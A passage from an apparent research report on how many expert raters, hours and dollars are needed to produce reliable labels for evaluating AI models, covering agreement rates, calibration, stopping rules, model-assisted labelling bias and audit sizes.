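| Measuring how accurate a model is | 1 on most items, plus a smaller set with reliable labels to correct the score |
| Measuring how opinion divides on each item | More than 10, and about 100 to estimate an even split within 10 points |
| Answer keys, reference sets for AI judges and test items for raters | 5 for 95 percent correct labels, 11 for 99 percent, or fewer on average with a stopping rule |
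| Safety verdicts that someone will act on one by one | At least 2 on every answer that might pass, more until one verdict has a clear lead, and adjudication of disputes |

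## Can the disagreement itself be reduced?

Better task design can reduce disagreement, and even a modest improvement can save a lot of expert time. If 99 percent of labels must be right, a fixed panel needs 25 raters at 60 percent agreement but only 7 at 80 percent. For 5,000 items at twenty minutes per judgment, the smaller panel saves 30,000 expert hours. With a stopping rule, the same rise in agreement cuts the average from 11.0 judgments per item to 3.9. A developer can therefore spend weeks improving the task before collecting labels and still save expert time overall.

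The savings are real only if agreement rises because raters make fewer mistakes. A rule that the longer answer always wins would push agreement close to 100 percent, but the labels would be useless.

### Supplying missing information

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is it safe for me to fly after my operation?" One physician pictures a knee operation two months ago and accepts an answer that says yes. Another pictures lung surgery last week and rejects the same answer. They would probably agree if the user had specified the operation and the date.

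HealthBench offers some evidence that such gaps matter. In a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders split:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Graders split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

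These tags explain only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement, even though physicians split twice as often on one group of cases as on the others. This is because a tag doesn't reliably predict whether physicians will split on a particular case. Physicians still agreed on 72 percent of the cases with missing context, and they split on some cases with no uncertainty.

The 3 percent figure understates the possible benefit. If supplying the missing facts lowered the third group's split rate to 13.2 percent, the rate across all three groups would fall from 19.2 to 13.3 percent, eliminating nearly a third of the splits. Agreement within the third group would rise from 72 to about 87 percent. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table of raters per item, getting 99 percent of labels correct would require a panel of five physicians instead of nine.

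That estimate is probably too high. Borgohain and Mariathas compared different prompts, and vague questions may be harder to grade for reasons other than missing facts. Nobody added those facts and had physicians grade the same cases again. A second set of tags, covering only whether the prompt had enough context, shows a smaller gap of 35.3 versus 25.8 percent.

Adding a date or a diagnosis to a prompt takes an expert a few minutes, so it saves time overall if it avoids even one judgment. But it also changes what the item tests. If the developer wants to know whether the chatbot asks about the operation before answering, the question has to stay vague. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the one on seeking context had the highest split rate, at 30.0 percent. For such items, the developer can instead tell raters whether an answer has to ask for the missing fact in order to pass.

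Raters also need a way to report that they can't decide. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, annotators learned when to treat a case as underdetermined. They flagged cases for adjudication if a verdict would have required guessing the user's history or intent.

### Replacing one verdict with yes-or-no criteria

Experts can agree almost perfectly when they only have to check specific facts. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 tasks in which an AI system produces professional work such as a spreadsheet or an engineering report. An expert prepared each task, solved it and listed what a correct solution must contain. The lists average 71 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently graded an AI system's work and agreed on 99.8 percent of verdicts, after weighting. By comparison, the professionals who compared finished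 work for GDPval agreed 70.8 percent of the time.

The yes-or-no format can't explain this by itself, because HealthBench's physicians also answered "met" or "not met" and agreed only about 77.5 percent of the time. The MKA criteria contain the expected answer, such as a figure with a tolerance or a required field, so graders need little judgment. The agreement study also used only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, and Singh and colleagues caution that their AI grader's results may not transfer to minor formatting checks.

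High agreement is also weak evidence that the criteria are right. If the author miscalculates a figure, all three graders will mark the correct figure as wrong. A second expert reviewed every MKA task, but a reviewer who sees the author's solution may overlook the same mistake. The accuracy of the final label depends heavily on the author and the reviewer, however many graders apply the criteria.

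Criteria can also hide a disagreement about priorities. The two psychiatrists from the start of the report would give identical answers to the four questions below, but they would weight them differently:

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Weight if safety comes first | Weight if engagement comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Urges the user to call now | Yes | No | 5 | 2 |
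| Asks about thoughts of suicide | No | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Asks what has been happening | No | Yes | 1 | 3 |

Answer 1 wins 10 to 8 with the first set of weights, and answer 2 wins 12 to 7 with the second. Graders would agree on every criterion, and the person who set the weights would have decided the winner.

Moving the decision to one person can still be an improvement, because the developer makes the choice once, in writing, instead of leaving it to whichever psychiatrist receives the item. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam argues that choices between competing priorities belong to the institution that runs the system. Her example is a customer service bot that could offer a refund immediately or try to fix the problem first. A majority vote among hired raters is a poor way to set that policy.

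Most of the expert time that criteria require goes into writing them. Each MKA task took an expert 3 to 8 hours, including collecting the input files and solving the task. Suppose preparation takes five hours and grading one output takes an hour. With a stopping rule and 70 percent agreement, a 99 percent reliable preference label takes about 6.3 one-hour comparisons, so the two methods take about the same time for the first output. After that, criteria take much less time, because the same list works for every other model's output. But if a chatbot prompt takes twenty minutes to judge and the developer will use it only once, five hours of preparation would be a waste, because 6.3 judgments take only about two hours.

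Specific criteria also make it easier to use a model for the grading. The AI grader in MKA matched the experts on 96.2 percent of verdicts, although it passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that most of the experts had marked as failed.

When a label requires interpretation, a developer can split the decision into a sequence of questions. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students sorted paragraphs of court opinions by their style of legal interpretation. Their reliability rose after the team introduced a chart that broke the choice into guided questions. But the students had already practised for several weeks, so experience may explain some of the improvement. The team also left out paragraphs that the students had labelled before their reliability was decent, which added to the hours needed.

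### Guidelines and calibration rounds

Raters also disagree because they interpret the same instructions differently. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on an AI model from the information company Thomson Reuters, recommend a workflow to find these differences early:

1. Choose experts from the right narrow specialty. A tax lawyer may be a poor judge of securities law.
2. Check the draft guideline for common faults, such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases.
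3. Have the experts independently label a small calibration batch, chosen to include varied and difficult cases.
4. Let them discuss their differences, then update the guideline.
5. Have them label the full set independently, measure agreement, and send back only the disputed items.
6. Ask a neutral expert to settle any deadlock.

The second step takes little effort and is often necessary. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found at least one of eight common faults in 77 percent of published guidelines for human evaluation in language research. The evidence for the first step is weaker. In HealthBench, physicians who graded cases in their own specialty were no less likely to disagree, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

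Chen and colleagues recommend the workflow from experience. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives before-and-after figures for two annotators who judged 120 recorded runs of AI agents. On one question, they agreed on 78 runs (65.0 percent) before recalibrating and 89 (74.2 percent) afterward.

The gain in agreement after recalibration would shrink the panel needed for 99 percent correct labels from 15 raters to 9 if verdicts were balanced and the gain were a real increase in accuracy. But both annotators answered "yes" at least 69 percent of the time, so chance agreement was high. Kappa after recalibration was only 0.306, the value balanced verdicts would give at about 65 percent agreement. There was also no comparison group without recalibration, and a change of 11 runs could be partly luck.

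Two annotators who talk often may also learn each other's habits and agree where a new rater using the same guideline would not. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, checked for this. Its two main annotators reached weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.71 on two scores. Two other annotators, who had not helped develop the guideline, then labelled 30 episodes and reached agreement of 0.90 and 0.78. The sample is small, but the result suggests the written rules produced the agreement.

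Developers should measure agreement on items that the raters haven't discussed. *RuleSafe-VL* leaves its calibration examples out of the reported agreement for this reason. A developer who repeats the pilot until agreement looks good may also stop after a lucky round, so the final figure should come from a fresh batch.

Calibration takes little time relative to the size of a large project. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), both raters score the same ten responses and discuss every difference of two points or more on a four-point scale. If each response took twenty minutes and the meeting two hours, a round like this would take twenty experts about 107 hours in total. If it raised agreement from 70 to 75 percent, the fixed panel needed for 99 percent correct labels would shrink from 11 raters to 9. Over 5,000 items, that would save about 3,300 hours.

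A developer can test a new guideline by randomly assigning items to raters who use either the old version or the new one. With two judgments per item, the test needs about 290 items in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70 to 80 percent, and about 1,250 in each group for a rise from 70 to 75 percent. Including some items with known answers would show whether accuracy rose too.

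### Letting AI models choose what experts see

A developer can have several AI models label every item and ask experts to review only the items on which the models disagree. The experts' answers can settle those items or help the developer fix the instructions for all the others.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested the second use on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had written an early codebook, a set of definitions and examples for 29 things a tutor might do. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 tutor utterances. The researchers picked utterances on which the models disagreed, and an AI model used the experts' input to revise the codebook. They then tested each version by having the six models label 4,032 other utterances and comparing the results with labels the experts had agreed on:

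| Codebook | Time per expert on the revision | Models match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by AI alone | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the AI's proposed revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled 60 contested utterances each and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version, after six months | – | 57.8% |

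The most useful input was a label with a reason, probably because an AI model can propose a rule for a borderline case but can't determine which label the experts would choose.

Making a good codebook takes more than the three hours. Each expert estimated that they had already spent about 300 hours on the wider project, so they knew the material well by the time they labelled the contested utterances. No group of experts labelled randomly chosen utterances, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from targeting disagreement. He and colleagues measured how well AI models followed the codebook, but human experts might not agree more when they use it.

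Model disagreement did point to difficult material. With the early codebook, the models scored 0.30 on the ten labels they disagreed on most and 0.66 on the ten they disagreed on least, where 1 is perfect. A developer who sends only disputed items to experts should therefore expect the experts to agree less often than in a pilot on ordinary items, and budget for more judgments per item.

The larger risk is in the items that experts never see. In the earlier test by Kohli, nine AI judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those labels contradicted the human majority. If a developer had accepted the unanimous labels, experts would have had almost a third less work. But even with perfect labels on the other 681 items, only 97.1 percent of the dataset would have matched the human majority, so a 99 percent target would have been impossible to meet.

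Checking a random sample of the items on which the models agree can reveal this problem. If experts establish reliable labels for 300 of these items and find no errors in the models' labels, the error rate among all the items on which the models agree is probably below 1 percent. If they find several errors, the developer needs experts to review more of these items.

### When raters see the model's answer first

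He et al. hid the models' labels from the experts who labelled contested utterances, because seeing them could have biased the experts' choices. Asking experts to correct a model's label may seem efficient, but it would carry this risk of bias.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this kind of bias with 410 crowd workers. The workers marked which themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of friends and family, appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw an AI model's labels, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

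Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. They also felt more confident. When Schroeder and colleagues used the resulting labels as an answer key, the model's measured performance rose, although the model hadn't changed.

Workers in the main experiment also took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Failures on the comprehension checks didn't change significantly, but those checks used labels on which nearly everyone agreed, so they couldn't show whether workers deferred to the model on close calls.

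This effect is especially misleading for a developer who uses agreement to decide how many raters to hire. Suppose raters who work alone are right 81.6 percent of the time and agree on 70 percent of items. They are then shown suggestions from a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and each rater independently accepts half of them without thinking. Agreement rises to 77 percent, while each rater's accuracy falls slightly, to 80.8 percent. At 77 percent agreement, the usual formula predicts that the majority vote of seven raters will be right 99 percent of the time. It would be right only 86 percent of the time, because the model's mistakes bias all seven raters toward the same wrong labels.

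The workers in this experiment weren't experts, and many of the excerpts had more than one defensible reading. Experts may be better at rejecting a bad suggestion on a factual question. But in the breast screening data, trained readers disagreed with a colleague's recall decision less often when they could see it, so expertise probably doesn't remove the effect.

As with adjudication, it is safer to have experts record their own verdict before they see the model's. The developer loses any time that starting from the model's answer would have saved, but can still use the experts' first verdicts to measure agreement and test the model.

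## How many expert hours does near-certainty take?

Suppose a developer wants labels for 10,000 items, each comparison takes an expert one hour, and two experts agree 70 percent of the time. One judgment per item takes 10,000 hours, or five person-years at 2,000 hours each, and gets about 82 percent of labels right. With panels of a fixed size, getting 99 percent of labels right takes 55 person-years, and 99.9 percent takes 95. Both totals are optimistic, because some errors remain no matter how many experts vote. If only a few hundred items need very reliable labels, the whole job takes less than six person-years.

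### How long does one judgment take?

Experts take from half a minute to three hours per judgment, and pictures are the quickest to judge. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts compared pairs of paintings, and their median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair. The work still took 108 hours because they made so many comparisons.

Short texts take a few minutes at most to judge. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute per item to judge how harmless or helpful AI responses were. Three clinical doctoral students took about two minutes to read a medical question with two responses for *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025). For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers compared or scored AI outputs on legal tasks. They completed 3,069 evaluations in about 242 hours, or just under five minutes each. The true average is a little higher,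 because the calculation leaves out 56 records of more than 30 minutes.

Physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) also compared two responses to a medical instruction, but they took about 30 minutes because they had to check the responses against a detailed rubric. A developer therefore can't budget expert hours from the type of item alone, because the instructions given to raters can change the time per judgment by a factor of 15.

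Finished professional work takes the longest to evaluate. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval comparisons took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes on average when a grader was reviewing a task for the first time. In *SURVEYFORGE* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), 20 computer scientists with PhDs spent one to three hours on each AI-written survey paper they evaluated.

| Source | Material | Time per judgment |
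|---|---|---|
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Two paintings | 21–28 seconds (median) |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | AI responses | Just under 1 minute |
| *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* | Medical question, two responses | About 2 minutes |
| *JudgmentBench* | Legal outputs | About 5 minutes |
| *ProMedical* | Two medical responses and a rubric | About 30 minutes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | Over 1 hour; 109 minutes on first review |
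| Yan and colleagues | Survey papers | 1–3 hours |

Near-certainty is affordable when judgments are short. Eleven five-minute judgments take 55 minutes, less than one GDPval comparison.

High agreement can also make up for slow judgments. The experts who read survey papers reached kappas of 0.79 on outlines and 0.71 on content. On a balanced two-way choice, a kappa of 0.71 means about 85 percent agreement, and a panel of five would get 99 percent of labels right if their mistakes were independent. Five two-hour judgments take ten hours per item, slightly less than the eleven hours needed for eleven one-hour judgments at 70 percent agreement.

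### One budget at three levels of agreement

Multiplying the 10,000 one-hour comparisons by the panel sizes derived earlier gives these totals, with person-years in brackets:

| Agreement | One judgment each | 95% of labels right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 hours (5) | 30,000 (15) | 70,000 (35) | 110,000 (55) |
| 70% | 10,000 hours (5) | 50,000 (25) | 110,000 (55) | 190,000 (95) |
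| 60% | 10,000 hours (5) | 130,000 (65) | 250,000 (125) | 430,000 (215) |

Reaching the 99 percent target takes 90 more person-years at 60 percent agreement than at 80 percent. If a 400-item pilot shows 70 percent agreement, the full job could still take from 90,000 to 150,000 hours because of the pilot's margin of error.

Stopping once one label has a four-vote lead lowers the average time needed for 99 percent certainty from 110,000 expert hours to about 63,000. For 99.9 percent, stopping at a five-vote lead lowers it from 190,000 hours to about 79,000.

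The value of extra expert hours falls quickly as panels grow. At 70 percent agreement, single judgments leave about 1,838 of the 10,000 labels wrong. Panels of 5, 11 and 19 leave about 462, 76 and 8 wrong, respectively.

| Change in panel size | Extra hours | Wrong labels corrected | Hours per corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 40,000 | 1,376 | 29 |
| 5 to 11 | 60,000 | 386 | 155 |
| 11 to 19 | 80,000 | 68 | About 1,170 |

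Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, gives an average rate of $91 an hour on its website. At that rate, the last step costs about $107,000 per corrected label. Few preference labels are worth correcting at that price, though one that would lead a medical chatbot to recommend a fatal dose might be.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of what AI models save leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive. Experts who rated the severity of cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's judged about 3 percent catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Most of the others were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, or bad without being dangerous. A developer who pays for 99.9 percent accuracy on every item would spend most of the money on labels where a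 mistake does little damage.

### What do the hours cost, and who can supply them?

Expert pay varies even more than agreement. *ProMedical* paid physicians $4 per item, or about $8 an hour at 30 minutes each. *CQA-Eval* (2025) hired physicians through the freelance site Upwork for $25 an hour, and Yan and colleagues paid their computer scientists $50 an hour. Mercor's advertisements offer doctors $110 to $250 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

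| Experts | Pay per hour | Cost of 110,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, *ProMedical* | $8 | $0.9 million |
| Physicians, *CQA-Eval* | $25 | $2.8 million |
| Computer scientists, Yan and colleagues | $50 | $5.5 million |
| Average expert, Mercor | $91 | $10 million |
| Doctors in Mercor's advertisements, Dagens PS | $110–250 | $12–28 million |
| Attorneys in recruiters' advertisements, PYMNTS | $400 | $44 million |

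Advertised rates may be higher than what most experts earn. Dagens PS describes a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labelers at least 26 euros an hour, but workers reported earning as little as 3 euros. The developer also pays the intermediary. Mercor's annualized gross revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, according to the same report. If Mercor pays its experts $4 million a day all year, they receive about $1.5 billion, so clients pay roughly a third more than the experts earn.

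Mercor's payments also give an idea of how many expert hours AI developers buy. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that 30,000 contractors share the daily $4 million. Mercor's website gives an average hourly rate of $91, while its chief executive has put the average at about $125. At those rates, $4 million buys 32,000 to 44,000 hours a day, so the 110,000-hour budget would take up Mercor's entire supply for about three days.

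Finding 55 person-years of expert work is harder than that suggests, because Mercor's contractors come from many professions and much of their work is writing difficult problems for AI models. If only 100 specialists can judge the items, and each has ten hours a week to spare, they would need 110 weeks. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the models whose answers they were comparing. Mercor's chief executive says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can deliver.

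Older datasets are a poor guide to what developers would pay for today. OpenAI's 2020 summarization dataset has 64,832 comparisons of short texts, most with one judgment. With eleven one-hour judgments per item, a dataset of that size would take 357 person-years. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that large-scale training on human feedback still typically uses only one judgment per comparison.

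Two newer projects kept expert hours down in different ways. GDPval limited its public test to 220 tasks. Each AI model produces three outputs per task and three graders judge each output, so evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about one person-year at an hour each. *ProMedical* limited the physicians' role by generating rubrics automatically and having experts audit and refine them. Its physicians needed half an hour per benchmark item, and at that rate, judging the 50,000 items in its training set, Preference-50k, just once would have taken 25,000 hours.

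### Why the real total is higher

The budget so far assumes that experts make independent mistakes, every item has a right answer, each judgment takes an hour, and nobody has to check the result. All four assumptions are harder to satisfy when the labels must be nearly certain.

If every expert gets the same 2 percent of items wrong, 200 of the 10,000 labels stay wrong however large the panel is. If the experts make ordinary mistakes on the rest, a panel of 11 gets 97.3 percent of labels right and a panel of 19 gets 97.9 percent. The developer would spend an extra 80,000 hours on the larger panel and still miss the 99 percent target.

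Correcting those labels takes a different kind of check, such as looking up every study that an answer cites. The check has to cover all 10,000 items, because the experts don't disagree on the misleading ones. At one hour per item, it takes 10,000 hours. If it catches half of the 200 errors, it takes 100 hours per corrected label, far less than going from 11 to 19 raters.

Experts who consult AI can also make the same errors. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and has caught some doing so. If six of eleven raters consult the same model and accept its answer, that answer becomes the label.

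A few ambiguous items can use up all the errors that an accuracy target allows. If raters split evenly on some items and the developer later adopts a standard that gives each one a right answer, about half of the earlier labels on those items will be wrong. If 2 percent of all items are like this, they use up every error allowed by a 99 percent target. For a 99.9 percent target, 0.2 percent is enough.

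Accepting more than one answer avoids some of this. For *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models recognise the urgency of medical cases, five emergency physicians rated each case on a four-level scale. Both their ratings and the final label could fall on the boundary between two neighbouring levels. The researchers dropped any case that at least three physicians wanted to remove, which left 667. A boundary label is less precise, but it doesn't turn a close call into an error. Developers who need a single winner for every item can't use this approach.

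Careful judgments also take longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, explaining a judgment aloud afterwards raised the total time from about one minute to six. If each judgment takes 109 minutes, as a first review does in GDPval, the 110,000-hour budget rises to about 200,000 hours. This higher estimate is probably more realistic for a panel, because every additional expert has to read the item for the first time.

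Extra care can reduce the total expert hours if it makes the experts more accurate. If it raises agreement from 70 to 80 percent, the panel needed for 99 percent correct labels shrinks from eleven to seven, which saves time as long as each judgment takes less than 57 percent longer. If agreement rises to 90 percent, three raters are enough, and each can take up to about 3.7 times as long before the total increases. Taking six times as long would use more hours even then, although the spoken explanations in *PERSONAJUDGE* weren't meant to improve accuracy.

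Time spent is not a reliable sign of care, though. In *MedPAIR* (2025), 36 physician trainees answered medical exam questions and marked which sentences mattered. They averaged 3.26 minutes on questions they got right and 3.30 minutes on questions they got wrong. Harder questions probably took longer and caused more mistakes, which could hide a benefit from working slowly.

### How many labels does an audit have to check?

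A developer who promises 99 percent correct labels needs evidence for it. The usual way to get it is to draw items at random, establish their answers by a more reliable method and count the wrong labels. If a share ε of all labels is wrong, the probability of finding no errors among n items is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 1 percent of labels wrong, 300 items would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The number of items needed is roughly 3/ε, so showing that fewer than 0.1 percent of labels are wrong takes about 3,000. If the audit finds errors, it has to be larger:

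| Wrong labels found | Items needed to show under 1% wrong | Items needed to show under 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

These numbers barely change with dataset size once the dataset is large. A million labels need the same 3,000 checks as 100,000 labels. A dataset of 10,000 labels needs about 2,600 error-free checks to meet the stricter target, or about a quarter of the dataset.

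To pass a 300-item audit that allows no errors at the first attempt, a developer needs labels that are much better than 99 percent correct. Labels that only just meet that target will usually fail. With a panel of 11 at 70 percent agreement, a sample of 300 contains 2.3 wrong labels on average and has none only one time in ten. With a panel of 19, it has none about four times in five.

The auditors' answers also have to be more reliable than the labels. Auditors who are right 99 percent of the time would wrongly reject about three correct labels in 300, so someone has to investigate every apparent error. If establishing each answer takes ten expert hours, with a fresh panel, a stopping rule and a search for sources, an audit of 300 items takes 3,000 hours and one of 2,600 items takes 26,000. If the auditors share the original experts' blind spots, even an audit that finds no errors could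 miss mistakes that both groups make.

### Near-certainty only where it matters

The developer can save most of these hours by requiring near-certainty only for the items that need it. Suppose the 10,000 items are pairs of AI-written reports for doctors. Most summarise routine visits, 400 recommend a change of treatment, and 100 give doses for children or for chemotherapy. At 70 percent agreement, the developer could collect one judgment on each routine item, wait for a two-vote lead on the 400 and wait for a four-vote lead on the 100:

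| Items | Rule | Average judgments per item | Total hours | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 routine | One judgment | 1 | 9,500 | 1,746 |
| 400 treatment changes | Lead of two | 2.9 | 1,143 | 19 |
| 100 doses | Lead of four | 6.3 | 629 | 0.3 |
| All 10,000 | | 1.13 | 11,272 | 1,765 |

The plan takes about 11,300 hours, or 5.6 person-years. Waiting for a four-vote lead on every item would take about 63,000 hours and would not make the dose labels more reliable. At $91 an hour, the extra hours would cost about $4.7 million.

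In return, the developer accepts that only 82 percent of the labels are right overall, hardly better than with one judgment on every item, so nobody should later use the routine labels as an answer key. The plan also doesn't measure rater agreement on the routine items. Adding a second judgment on a tenth of them would do that and take another 950 hours.

The total hours change little if the experts agree less than expected, so a developer who tracks only hours would miss the drop in accuracy. At 60 percent agreement, the same rules take about 11,700 hours, but only 97.9 percent of the dose labels are correct, instead of 99.7 percent. Waiting for a lead of five on the doses would bring them back above 99 percent and add about 240 hours.

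A dose label can be wrong even with a four-vote lead, because raters can make the same mistake. There are only 100 dose labels, so the developer can have a specialist check each one against published dosing guidance. At three hours per label, this adds 300 hours.

This depends on knowing in advance which items matter. If the sorter misses 10 of the 100 doses, those 10 each get only one judgment, and the expected number of wrong dose labels rises from 0.3 to about 2. Sorting is quick compared with judging. At two minutes per item, one person can sort all 10,000 in 333 hours. A second person sorting independently adds another 333 hours, and if each misses one dose in ten, both will miss the same dose only about one time in a hundred.

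Some dangers aren't visible at a glance. A routine summary becomes dangerous if the AI model has left out an allergy, and an expert may discover this only while judging it. The expert who makes the single judgment can flag such items for more votes in almost no extra time, but won't flag an omission they overlook.

Sorting items by difficulty is harder than sorting them by importance. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was in MultiPref. They suggest that the extra questions workers had to answer may have obscured any connection. Asking workers whether their preference was clear or slight improved the reward model's score on an outside test by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Using the agreement among an item's four raters improved the score by 3 points. But getting four ratings on all 10,000 items would take 40,000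 hours, more than three times as many as the whole tiered plan requires.
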